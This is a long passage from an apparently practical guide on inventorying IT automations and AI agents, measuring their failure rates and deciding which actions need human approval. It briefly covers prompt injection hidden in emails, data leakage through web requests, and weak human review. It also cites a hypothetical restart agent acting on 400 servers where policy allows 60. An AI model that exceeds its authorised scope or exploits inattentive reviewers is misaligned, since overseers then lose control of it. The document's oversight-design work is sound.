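Anthropic's figures don't include how long each approval took, but an organisation can often calculate this from its own records. Suppose an engineer at the retailer approves 40 restarts in two minutes. At three seconds each, she can't have checked for a payment run before every one. Ten seconds might be enough for a familiar server and a well-written request, so no single cut-off suits every action type. The retailer could time a few engineers as they check requests properly, then mark any much faster approval as "approved, probably not reviewed".

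Measuring how quickly engineers approve requests will miss an engineer who waits a minute and then approves without reading. For important action types, the retailer could copy the experiment: occasionally insert a request that should be refused, with the command behind it disabled, and count how many people approve it.

### Writing the record

After the search, the retailer writes one record for each automation. Each record must include the automation's owner, trigger, action types and access, whether anyone approves each action, how to undo a mistake, and when someone last reviewed it. The record below is for the forgotten script that unlocks staff accounts after 30 minutes. An engineer found the script in the directory's audit log, but it wasn't listed in any register.

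| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Service desk manager, since October 2026; nobody before that |
| Trigger | Timer on an old file server, every five minutes |
| Action types | Lists locked accounts; unlocks those locked for 30 minutes or more, to spare staff a call to the service desk |
| Access | Its own service account, which can unlock any employee's account and also reset any employee's password |
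| Approval | None required and none recorded; no policy authorises the script |
| Way to undo | Lock the account again, which takes about a minute; anything an intruder did in the meantime needs separate repair |
| Last review | 6 October 2026, the first |

Two of the entries need attention whatever the retailer decides about new agents. The script can reset passwords, which it doesn't need to do, and nobody authorised it to unlock accounts. Measurements such as how often it runs and how often it unlocks the wrong account come later.

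CIS requires a service account's record to include only a department owner, a purpose and a review date. Microsoft adds permissions, links to the resources and scripts concerned, a risk assessment, a review interval and an expected lifetime. Neither list includes the approval step or a way to undo mistakes, probably because both are meant to keep service accounts out of the wrong hands. Both are also organised by account, which doesn't work when one account runs several scripts.

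IF4IT's minimum record for an AI agent has about thirty items, including the agent's model, prompts and incident history. For 200 automations, that would mean keeping about 6,000 entries up to date, compared with 1,400 for the retailer's seven-item record. A long record may be worth the effort for an agent that can move money, but it would probably be out of date within months for a script that deletes old log files.

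Finding an owner is often the slowest part. For agents, Microsoft separates the owner, who handles the technical side, from the sponsor, who is responsible for the agent's business purpose and decides whether it should continue. The distinction also helps with old scripts, because the engineer who can repair one may not know whether anyone still needs it. If an owner doesn't respond to a review, Microsoft suggests disabling the account but not deleting it until the review is complete. Complaints may then identify people who depend on it.

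### Estimating what the search missed

Comparing the two lists gives a rough idea of how many automations are still hidden. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's registers list 120 automations, its logs show 150, and 90 appear in both. The retailer has then found 120 + 150 − 90 = 180 different automations.

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total. The registers contain 90 of the 150 automations in the logs, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the retailer's automations, then 120 is 60% of the total, and the total is 200:

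120 × 150 / 90 = 200

About 20 automations would then remain undiscovered. Chance alone could move the estimate of the total by about 13 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that whether an automation is in one list is unrelated to whether it is in the other, which is seldom true. A central IT team tends to register its jobs and give each one a logged account. A script written in a hurry may be missing from the registers and also run where nobody keeps logs. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

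Suppose the retailer has 200 automations, 100 run by the central team and 100 by other departments. The registers contain 90 of the central team's automations and 30 of the others, while the logs show 90 and 60, so the totals are still 120 and 150. If the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 81 central automations and 18 others, or 99 in total. The formula then gives 120 × 150 / 99, or about 182. The retailer would have found 171 automations and would estimate that it was missing 11, when it was missing 29. Estimating each group separately would remove the error in this example, but the retailer would have to know which differences between its automations affected their chances of appearing in each list.

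Scripts that could never appear in either list are a worse problem, because they don't affect the estimate at all. Another 80 scripts running on unlogged machines would not change it.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the registers mostly cover the retailer's own machines and the logs mostly cover its cloud services, because few automations can then appear in both. It also happens if engineers fail to recognise the same job under two names. If they missed ten matches in the original lists, the overlap would fall from 90 to 80 and the estimate would rise to 225. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning when it is well above the number already found. An estimate close to that number is weak evidence that the search is complete.

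### How far back the logs go

Some automations run too rarely to appear in the logs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025) reports that Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days, and AWS (2025) describes a searchable 90-day CloudTrail history of management events, which are mostly changes to how resources are set up.

A quarterly job runs about every 91 days, so a randomly chosen 30-day period of logs has about a one in three chance of including a run. A 90-day period will almost always include one. For a yearly job, the chances are about 8% with 30 days of logs and 25% with 90.

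Jobs don't run at random times, and many finance jobs cluster around the end of a quarter. If the retailer has twelve quarterly jobs that all run in the first week of April, July, October and January, a search of the logs from mid-April to mid-May will find none of them, not the four expected from the simple calculation. It would do better to choose a window that includes a quarter-end, and to start copying its logs to longer-term storage before the old ones expire. For the same reason, a month without complaints doesn't prove that a disabled account was unused.

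AI agents can be hard to inventory because some are short-lived. According to Microsoft, an agent might exist for only minutes, or an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. A list of the accounts that exist at one moment will miss most of these agents, and counting every identity in the logs will produce thousands of records for a single automation. In Microsoft's system, each agent identity comes from a template, so grouping events by the template's identifier reduces them to one record that can be assigned to an owner.

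Some automations may not run in any window. The retailer might have a playbook that moves its website to another data centre if the main one loses power, which may never have happened. An engineer will find that playbook only by reading the registers, and she will have to work out from its instructions what it would do.

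## How a record of actions becomes a measured baseline

The retailer's record for its account-unlocking script lists the script's owner, trigger and access, but not how often the script unlocks an account that should have stayed locked. To find out, an engineer has to count the script's actions over a stated period and check how each one turned out. She groups the counts by action type because several programs may restart services, and the managers need to know how restarts turn out regardless of which program performs them. She also keeps separate figures for each program, in case one causes most of the failures.

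### What to count

Six measures cover most action types. Runs are how many times the action took place, and the unsupervised share is the proportion of runs that took effect without approval. Failures are runs with the wrong outcome, whether the software stopped with an error or did something it shouldn't have. Reversals are runs that someone later undid. Time to detection is how long a wrong action was in effect before anyone noticed, and the largest harm is the worst consequence of any single failure in the period.

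Failures and reversals only partly overlap. If a manager adds an employee to a project's group and removes her when the project ends, the manager has reversed the change but nothing failed. A restart that interrupts a customer's payment is a failure that nobody can reverse. Reversals are still worth counting, because people often undo a mistake without reporting it.

The engineer needs a written definition of failure for each action type before she starts, because if she decided case by case, her count would depend on how lenient she felt. For a service restart, which restarts one program and not the whole machine, she might count as a failure any case where the service needed another restart within the hour or was working properly beforehand. An account unlock fails if the account stays locked or if the person trying to get in wasn't its owner.

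Here is an invented baseline for five of the retailer's action types over 90 days.

| Action type | Runs | Unsupervised | Failures | Reversals | Median time to detection | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk clean-up | 4,000 | 100% | 4 (0.1%) | 3 | 2 days | A day's sales report lost |
| Account unlock | 1,200 | 100% | 6 (0.5%) | 5 | 9 hours | An intruder read one employee's email overnight |
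| Service restart | 900 | 80% | 9 (1%) | Not possible | 4 minutes | Checkout down for 12 minutes |
| Group-membership change | 300 | 20% | 6 (2%) | 11 | 16 days | A temporary worker could open salary files for 40 days |
| Deletion of idle virtual machines | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 | No failures found | None found |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and companies delete idle ones to save money.

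The restarts failed ten times as often as the disk clean-ups, but staff noticed a bad restart within minutes because customers complained. Incorrect group changes lasted for weeks because people who were given too much access didn't complain. A single score for each action type would hide this difference.

The overall rates can also mislead when people approved some of the runs. Suppose four of the six wrong group changes were among the 60 that nobody approved, and two were among the 240 that someone approved. The failure rate is then 6.7% without approval and 0.8% with it, and the 2% in the table matches neither rate. The engineer should record the two groups separately, although six failures are too few to measure the gap precisely and the unapproved changes may have been harder.

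### Choosing a denominator and a period

A failure count means little without the number of chances to fail, which is easy to get wrong. If a script mostly does nothing, counting every run can make it look much safer than it is. The unlocking script wakes every five minutes, so it starts 25,920 times in 90 days, but it unlocks an account only 1,200 times. Dividing its six failures by the number of starts gives a failure rate of 0.02%, but the rate per unlock is 0.5%.

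Vendors' dashboards have the same weakness. Help desks often report a deflection rate, roughly the share of requests that never reach staff. ITSM.tools' *Agentic AI in ITSM* cautions that vendors define this rate inconsistently and that the share of problems resolved is usually well below the dashboard figure. If an employee gives up on a chatbot and borrows a colleague's laptop, the request may still count as deflected.

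Surveys usually count people rather than actions. Help Net Security reports that in the Ivanti survey, 68% of IT professionals had seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations, and 16% said such errors had reached live systems. Someone whose software made one such error in ten thousand actions counts the same as someone whose software made hundreds. The survey shows that the problem is common, but an organisation can't use it to estimate how often its own software will fail.

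The retailer needs totals as well as rates. If it quadruples its restarts to 3,600 and halves the failure rate to 0.5%, each restart is more reliable, but customers will experience 18 failures instead of nine.

Both totals and rates need a stated period, partly because some periods are unrepresentative. A baseline from July to September leaves out a retailer's Christmas trade, when a restart is more likely to interrupt a sale. The engineer also has to wait before closing the count. If half of all wrong group changes take more than 16 days to be discovered, on day 90 she will be missing more than half of those made in the final 16 days. She could count changes made up to day 90 but keep looking for failures until day 150.

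### When a success message is wrong

A success message usually means that a system accepted a command. Microsoft's *execute mitigations* describes an incident-handling agent whose log records who triggered each action, what changed, why, and whether it succeeded. Suppose an agent with a log like this is asked to add Amina Khan to the payroll group but adds Anna Khan instead. The directory accepts the change, and the log records a success.

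Help Net Security's *Companies push AI, sysadmins keep it on a short leash* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Action1, in which system administrators reported AI assigning permissions to the wrong user, wrongly granting or revoking access, and misclassifying, moving or deleting files. Counting error messages would miss most of these mistakes, because the software did complete an action.

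The engineer therefore needs evidence other than the command's own result. After a restart, a separate program can load the website and try to place a test order. For a group change, she can compare the new member's name with the original request. Disk clean-ups are harder to check because people don't notice a missing file until they need it. She might pick 100 clean-ups at random, list the files each one deleted and ask the owners whether they needed any, ideally while backups still exist.

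### What sixty clean deletions prove

None of the retailer's 60 deletions failed, but the true failure rate could still be well above zero. Suppose each deletion independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance that one deletion succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n deletions in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, the retailer would have about a 30% chance of seeing all 60 deletions succeed. If p were 10%, the chance would be about 0.2%, so a rate that high is hard to believe.

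By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance of such a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound, which is 4.9% for 60 deletions. It is approximately 3/n, or 5% here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

The bound is the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the actual rate may be far lower. A related calculation for action types with failures gives upper bounds of about 0.23% for disk clean-ups, 1.0% for account unlocks, 1.7% for restarts and 3.9% for group changes. The retailer therefore can't rule out a higher failure rate for deletions, which had no failures in 60 runs, than the upper bound for group changes, which had six in 300.

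To bring the upper bound for deletions below 1%, the retailer would need 299 deletions in a row without a failure, which would take about 15 months at the current pace. Getting below 0.1% would take 2,995 deletions, or more than 12 years. The same arithmetic applies to spot checks. If the engineer checks 100 disk clean-ups and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of all clean-ups could still have deleted something important.

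These figures depend on assumptions that real software often breaks. Suppose the agent made its 60 deletions in five batches of 12, using one list of idle machines for each batch. A faulty list would probably cause errors throughout that batch, so the retailer has seen only five independent trials. With n = 5, the upper bound is 45%.

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If staff notice only half the wrongly deleted machines, the upper bound doubles to nearly 10%. And the bound applies only to future deletions that resemble the past ones. Sixty deletions of small test machines are little help in predicting what will happen when the agent starts deleting machines that hold customer data.

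A person approved each of the 60 deletions, so the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer. If the reviewer also rejected five requests to delete machines that were still in use, the agent was wrong in five of 65 proposals, or 7.7%. The retailer can calculate this only if it keeps the rejected proposals, which don't appear in an audit log of completed changes.

### Fixify's figures from 40 companies

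Fixify sells an automation service that keeps a record of the actions its agents propose. The agents plan a response to an employee's IT request and propose actions, which an analyst approves or rejects. *How agentic AI is changing IT* (Fixify, August 2026) covers 17,929 plans, the 147,351 actions within them, and 52,689 executions of skills, which are specific tasks such as resetting a password. The data come from more than 40 customers from March to June.

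Agents handled about a third of the actions, all under analysts' supervision, so the study can't show how well agents would perform unsupervised.

Analysts rejected 27% of proposed actions in March and 16% in June. Accounts of the study disagree about what another pair of figures measures, 23% in March and 41% in June. The consultancy Okoone's *AI agents now handle one-third of IT actions* describes them as the share of proposals that people approved, while Techstrong IT describes them as the share of actions that AI carried out. Techstrong IT's reading fits better with Fixify's own summary, which gives a similar AI-executed share for customers of different sizes.

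If Okoone's reading were right, analysts would have neither approved nor rejected 50% of proposals in March and 43% in June, but most of those proposals probably never needed a decision. Okoone reports that agents typically mapped out about 15 possible actions for a request and carried out two. For example, a plan might include creating an account if the employee doesn't have one, and the agent drops that step when it finds the account. Techstrong IT reports that conditional steps like this fell from 48% of the total in March to 25% in June, while the median plan shrank from 18 steps to 13. Other steps are waiting periods or instructions for an analyst. The published figures don't show how many proposals ended in each of these ways.

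The answer affects how good the agents look. On Okoone's reading, analysts reached a decision on 57% of June's proposals and rejected 16% of all proposals, or 28% of those they judged. On the same reading, they rejected 54% of the proposals they judged in March. The improvement is about as large either way, but a 28% rejection rate would leave the agents much further from working alone than a 16% rate.

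A falling rejection rate may mean that the agents have improved, since Fixify says each decision teaches its system what a team considers acceptable. It may also mean that the analysts have become less careful, as Claude Code's testers did after dozens of requests. Thoughtworks' *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* describes the same doubt. When the consultancy's agents began answering low-risk requests, it had to ask whether reviewers were still checking the output or simply approving it. To tell the two explanations apart, Fixify's customers could have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of each month's approved actions.

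A change in Fixify's mix of customers could also explain part of the rise in the AI-executed share. The median share was 26% among the smallest third of customers and 42% among the largest third. If large customers supplied a higher proportion of the actions in June than in March, the overall share would have risen even if no company had changed how it used the agents.

Fixify recorded 9.6% of skill executions as failures. The rate was 13.5% for identity and access management, which covers accounts and permissions, and 18.5% for employee onboarding and offboarding. Okoone reports that changes to employees' identity records failed three to nine times as often as hardware and connectivity changes. Identity failures matter because 84% of agents' changes went through a customer's identity provider, the system that controls logins.

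In 48% of failures, the agent could not find the user, group or account it was looking for, and another 29% involved invalid input. Fixify, which sells agents and so has a reason to blame the customer's data, calls roughly three-quarters of the failures "data problems, not AI problems". Out-of-date directories surely cause many of them, but an agent will also fail to find its target if it misspells a group's name or chooses the wrong account.

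According to Techstrong IT, some "target not found" results meant that the requested change had already been made. For example, an agent that tries to remove a former employee from a group will find nothing if someone removed him yesterday, but the company still has the outcome it wanted. If every "target not found" result were harmless like this, the failure rate would fall from 9.6% to about 5%, but the true reduction must be smaller because only some of them were. The 9.6% figure can also understate failures, because it doesn't include cases where an agent successfully gives access to the wrong person unless someone checks the outcome.

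The study covers companies that had already chosen Fixify, so an average IT department should not expect the same results. The study is still more useful than a survey for deciding what to measure. The retailer could calculate its own rejection and failure rates for each action type and record the reason for every failure in the same way.

### What other measurements count

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* counts tool calls, each of which is a single request by an AI model to use other software. According to a summary on the website Dear Hueman, software engineering made up nearly half of the calls through Anthropic's public service, while customer service, sales, finance and several other fields each made up a few per cent at most. An average over all the calls is therefore weighted heavily toward programming and would be a poor guide to account unlocks, even though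 the study covers far more actions than the retailer will ever log.

A baseline that reported only the median would miss a change in the longest runs. In the same summary, the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest stretches followed a different pattern. Long unattended runs are the most likely to go far wrong before anyone looks, so the retailer should also record the longest time to detection.

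Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own AI research and development its models lead. The scale has six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and AI "leads" at AL4, where people still supervise the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts under close human direction. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems.

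So the same company could describe itself as over 90% automated or as 26% automated, depending on the level it chose to report. Neither figure measures how often the work was wrong. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that outsiders can't follow the trend because each AI company uses its own metrics. OpenAI, for example, reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, a ratio that can't be converted into Anthropic's percentages.

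Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledges in its September 2026 post on the index. A model might rate its own contribution too generously. If Anthropic also used a newer model for the August ratings than for the February ones, the change of rater could explain part of the increase. The company could test this by having the newer model rate February's work again and asking people to rate a sample from both months. The retailer would need the same check if it used an AI model to decide which of its 900 restarts had failed.

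Telecom companies use a narrower method. TM Forum, an industry association, assesses the autonomy of one scenario at a time instead of grading a whole network. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe TM Forum's assessment of their employer, the Japanese mobile operator Rakuten Mobile, which scored 4.0 for software that saves energy in its radio network. The software collects performance data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand and decides whether to reduce power use in each cell, the area that one set of antennas serves. It reduces power by switching off two of a 4G cell's four transmitters or taking a 5G cell out of service. If service gets worse, the software undoes the change, and it opens a ticket for staff when failures recur.

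The score applies only to certain forms of energy saving, and TM Forum lists the scenario as partial and the assessment tool as an early test version. TM Forum validates the assessment method and the supporting evidence, but it doesn't measure how well the network performs. The energy saving of about 20% is Rakuten's own estimate. An IT department could usefully state exactly which actions its assessment covers, as this one does, but it would have to add its own data on failures and harm.

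Any baseline can lose data when the thing being measured is shut down or deleted. A 5G cell that is out of service produces no performance data, so Rakuten's software relies partly on measurements from the 4G network underneath. The retailer's deleted virtual machines likewise produce no data to show whether anyone still needed them. For such actions, the engineer has to decide in advance where else evidence of a mistake would appear, such as in failed connection attempts to a deleted machine's address.

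### When a baseline goes stale

A baseline becomes unreliable when the software, its surroundings or its workload changes enough to alter the results, as when an agent's AI model is replaced. In September 2026, Thoughtworks decided to move all the agents that sort its incoming IT requests from general language models to decision models, which are cheaper, specialised models that classify and decide without writing open-ended text. The old failure rate no longer applies to such an agent, because the part that chooses each action is new, even if its name, account, permissions and inventory entry stay the same. The number of requests arriving each day is still valid, because it doesn't depend on the model.

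Frequent updates limit how much an organisation can learn from live use. Suppose the supplier of the retailer's deletion agent releases a new model every 60 days. The agent makes about 40 deletions in that time. Even if all of them go well, the upper bound on the failure rate falls only to 7.2% before the count starts again. The retailer could run the new model on old requests, without deleting anything, and compare its choices with the earlier ones. This would reveal many differences quickly, but it couldn't show the consequences of a choice that the old model never made.

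Some agents change without an update. Microsoft's incident-handling agent uses its memory of past incidents, so its mix of actions may shift as that memory grows. Even a fixed script that has worked for years may start to fail if its surroundings change, such as when the retailer merges two departments and renames their groups.

The retailer can have specific events trigger some of its reviews: a new model, wider permissions, a switch from proposing actions to taking them, or a major reorganisation. To detect gradual changes, it can compare each month's results with the baseline. Nine failed restarts in 90 days is an average of three a month. If nothing has changed, eight or more failures should occur in about one month out of 80, so eight failures would justify an investigation. Five would not, because chance alone produces at least that many in nearly one month out of five.

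Rare actions won't produce enough failures for a monthly comparison. A count of zero would look the same whether the agent had become safer, become more dangerous or stopped running. For the 60 deletions, the engineer should therefore review the baseline whenever the agent or the machines it can reach change, and otherwise at fixed dates.

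## How the baseline is used to decide which actions to automate

Once the retailer's managers know how often disk clean-ups, account unlocks and group changes go wrong, they can decide which ones to let software perform without supervision. They need to decide separately for each type of action, because one program often performs several types, and mistakes in some would do much more harm than mistakes in others.

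Suppose the service desk has an agent that reads tickets, unlocks accounts, adds people to groups and deletes the accounts of staff who have left. If the managers set one autonomy level for the whole agent, a level chosen for deletions will require someone to approve every ticket it reads, while a level chosen for reading will let it delete accounts unsupervised. An average failure rate for the agent would be just as unhelpful. Fixify's overall rate, for example, was 9.6%, but its rate for tasks involving staff who were joining or leaving was 18.5%.

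Some schemes classify whole systems. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI agents into four scopes by how much they can do and how closely people oversee them. This may help a security team see which systems need most attention, but it would give the service desk's agent a single label for four very different tasks. Reavis left open whether one system might deserve level 3 on his scale for some actions and level 1 for others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a good reason to think it might: judged only by the kind of action, an agent that reads data without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click.

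Even "write a file" can be too broad an action type. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific-computing platform whose coding agents may edit a user's project files without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changing certain settings files there could alter the agents' own permissions.

Deciding on each action separately can also miss harmful combinations. Reading customer records and fetching a web page may each look safe, but an agent that does both can put a customer's details into the web request. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded runs of an AI agent under different approval rules. They could identify the responsible action in 29 successful attacks. A rule that required approval for writing but not reading covered 18 of these actions. Another rule also treated web requests as a possible way to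 leak data the agent had already read. It covered all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The replay used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and couldn't show what the agent would have tried next if someone had refused approval.

### Recording the decisions in a matrix

Zeltser designed his Security Autonomy Matrix, which SANS published in August 2026, to record such decisions for AI systems. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing emails from mailboxes, and gives every class of action in it an autonomy level from manual to independent. There are five classes:

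- Read covers looking up data.
- Write covers changes that the AI can reverse by itself in the same system.
- Send covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the AI.
- Spend covers committing money or other resources.
- Delete covers changes that nobody can reverse without a saved copy or rebuilding what was lost.

Disconnecting a laptop from the network is a Write, because the same product can reconnect it. Killing a running program is a Delete, because the contents of its memory can't be recovered. By this test, the retailer's restart agent already performs Deletes. Zeltser would still allow a high autonomy level for restarting stuck services, because their memory holds nothing worth keeping. He would set a low level for stopping a suspicious program, because its memory may be the only evidence of an attack.

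To choose a level, he compares how fast damage from a mistake could spread with how fast someone could undo it. If the damage could spread faster, a person should approve the action. The baseline helps because it records how long mistakes go unnoticed, and nobody starts to undo a mistake before noticing it. An engineer at the retailer can reverse a wrong group change in a minute, but the median wrong change went unnoticed for 16 days, and a temporary worker given access by mistake needs only minutes to copy salary files. By contrast, staff noticed bad restarts in about four minutes.

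A good record is weaker evidence when an agent reads material from outsiders, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page. The agent's record on thousands of ordinary emails is little evidence of how it will respond to a hostile one. In these workflows, Zeltser recommends requiring approval for any class of action whose mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, or at least setting tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

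People may also disagree about what they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to grade 536 agent tools on a five-step scale of reversibility. When Sufi rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. The retailer should therefore record the reason for each classification as well as the result.

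Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that record the authority AI already has, based on how the workflow runs today rather than how anyone intended it to run. The retailer's first row might look like this.

| Column | Entry for the restart agent |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Restarting servers that fail their health checks |
| Autonomy by class of action | Read: independent. Delete (restarts): independent on all 400 servers, although policy allows only 60 |
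| Accountable person | Head of infrastructure |
| Gate (where a person can approve, stop or reverse an action) | None before a restart; an engineer reads the list each morning |
| Residual risk and safeguard | A restart could interrupt payments; no safeguard on production servers |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiry | Any restart outside the 60 servers; expires 31 December 2026 |

The second entry is the most useful because it shows the gap between policy and practice to the person accountable for it. The retailer should also add rows for its old scripts. Zeltser wrote the matrix for AI, but a script that unlocks the wrong account does the same damage as an agent would.

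Every row has an expiry date. If the accountable person hasn't renewed the row by then, everything the AI did at the conditional or independent level, including reading, drops to supervised. A website could then stay down overnight while a restart request waits for an engineer who is asleep, so the retailer should avoid expiry dates when staff are away, such as New Year's Eve.

The matrix is new and its sample entries are invented, so an organisation has no tested values to copy. Choosing the level is the hardest part, and it still depends on judgement.

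### Four verdicts on existing behaviour

For each action type that already runs unsupervised, managers can leave it alone and document it, return it to approval, redesign it so that staff can undo mistakes, or extend it to more cases.

The retailer's disk clean-ups are good candidates to keep running without supervision, because they failed four times in 4,000 runs and the worst result was a lost sales report. Documenting them still gives the script an owner, a written limit on which folders it may empty, and a date for the next review.

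Group changes should probably require approval again, since four of the six mistakes were among the 60 changes that nobody approved. The restart agent should also have less authority unless the managers decide that it should handle production servers. Managers who commission a baseline to justify more automation should expect to find reasons to reduce it in some areas.

Actions whose worst outcome is permanent are good candidates for redesign. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Deleting the wrong machine is just as permanent when an engineer approves it as when an agent acts alone. Approval can make such mistakes rarer, but only changing the action itself makes recovery possible.

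Service restarts might be a good candidate for extending the system's authority, because people still approve 180 of the 900 and a website stays down while the system waits for approval. But those 180 may involve the checkout or other services that engineers thought too delicate to restart automatically. If so, the 720 unsupervised restarts of other services are weak evidence for removing the approval step.

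### When approval is worth its cost

A reviewer prevents a loss only if the software proposes something wrong and the reviewer notices. The average value of one review is therefore

value of a review = p × r × c

where p is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, r is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c is the average cost of a wrong action. Approval pays if this value is higher than the cost of the review.

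Suppose a review takes four minutes of an engineer's time, costs $4, and catches 70% of mistakes. Group changes go wrong 2% of the time and cost $500 on average when they do, so each review prevents an average of $7 in losses (0.02 × 0.7 × $500). That is more than the review costs, so the retailer should keep approval for group changes and require it for the 60 that had none. Account unlocks go wrong 0.5% of the time and cost $40 when they do, so each review prevents an average of $0.14 in losses (0.005 × 0.7 × $40). Requiring approval for all 1,200 unlocks would cost $4,800 a quarter and prevent $168 in losses, so the retailer should not require it.

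*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) also links volume to cost in a formal model. The total cost of oversight is the expected number of times a process reaches each decision, multiplied by the extra cost of sending that decision to a person, and summed over all decisions.

The 2% failure rate for group changes is slightly wrong, however, because it mixes reviewed and unreviewed changes. Using the 0.8% rate for reviewed changes would be worse. That rate is low because reviewers were catching mistakes, so using it would make a review appear to be worth only $2.92 and not worth keeping. If reviewers catch 70% of mistakes, a failure rate of 0.8% after review means that about 2.7% of proposals were wrong, and each review was worth about $9.50.

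The 70% catch rate and the $150 for a failed restart are both invented figures, and the catch rate may be too high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent on tasks with defects that produced no warning. They resolved 27.8% of these tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 23 cases, they only made a general check, such as running an existing example again. Participants had to repair the fault as well as notice it, which is harder than rejecting a request, but the retailer should still check whether its decisions change at lower catch rates.

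| Action type | Error rate | Average cost of an error | Value of a review if 70% caught | If 51.4% caught | If 27.8% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group change | 2% | $500 | $7.00 | $5.14 | $2.78 |
| Service restart | 1% | $150 | $1.05 | $0.77 | $0.42 |
| Account unlock | 0.5% | $40 | $0.14 | $0.10 | $0.06 |

Reviewing an average account unlock isn't worth $4 even if the reviewer catches every mistake. Reviewing group changes is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 40% of mistakes. If they catch only 27.8%, then by the formula the review costs more than it saves, but each change still carries an expected loss of $10. The retailer would do better to replace the review with a more effective check, such as a program that compares the new member's name with the name on the request.

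The retailer can measure its own catch rate by planting requests that should be refused, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The same paper suggests setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents or adding staff when requests exceed it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns against overloading reviewers. A needless approval step can make a useful one less effective by tiring the reviewers. If reviewing 1,200 unlocks cut the engineers' catch rate for group changes from 70% to 50%, each group-change review would be worth $5 instead of $7.

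A better display may make reviews faster without making them more accurate. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with a redesigned display, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

The retailer also has to decide how thorough a review should be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up facts before accepting a draft. It caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so nine lookups saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. A single lookup would save time above about 1.6%. A quick check can therefore be worthwhile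 where a full one isn't, at least when someone has measured the reviewer's catch rate.

The calculation should also include the cost of waiting. If the retailer loses $20 for every minute the checkout is down and an engineer takes five minutes to answer at night, the wait adds $100 to the $4 cost of approving a restart. For restarts, this delay is a stronger argument for extending the system's authority than the reviewer's wages.

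The simple formula treats each mistake separately, but one unreviewed error can cause others. For example, an agent might add an employee to the wrong group, and a second agent might then give her access to everything that group's members can use. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the average cost per action as

T(a) = k(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

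where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, k is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything if h is more than k, and otherwise review nothing. If errors do spread and h is less than k, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (k − h)/2βh, up to a maximum of 100%. With h at 30% of k and β at 1.5, this comes to 78%, so people would review about one action in five.

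The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. The model still gives a reason to keep reviewing some low-stakes actions when other software uses their results. When the book adds legal duties and a limited number of reviewers to the model, the solution is a separate autonomy level for each class of action.

### Rare mistakes that nobody can undo

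An average cost can hide a rare, expensive mistake. One of the retailer's six bad unlocks let an intruder read an employee's email overnight. If investigating that one had cost $5,000 and the other five had cost $40 each, the average would be about $867, and a review would be worth $3.03 instead of $0.14. This is still below $4, but not by much. The retailer could leave ordinary accounts unsupervised and require approval for administrators and payroll staff, because there are fewer of those accounts and an intruder could do more damage with them.

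Deciding whether to automate the deletion of idle virtual machines is harder because the retailer has seen no failures. Suppose that one proposed deletion in 5,000 would destroy the only copy of customers' orders, at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss is $400 per deletion, so a review that catches 70% of such mistakes is worth $280. But 60 deletions have a 98.8% chance of including no such mistake, and at 240 deletions a year, the retailer would wait about 20 years on average to see one. Until then, if the retailer estimated the value of a review from its own records, it would get zero.

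The calculation is still too imprecise to use with the 4.9% upper bound on the failure rate. If every failure might cost $2 million, a review could be worth anything from nothing to about $68,000. A $2 million loss once in 20 years also has the same average as paying about $100,000 a year, although a company with $1 million in reserves could survive only the yearly payments.

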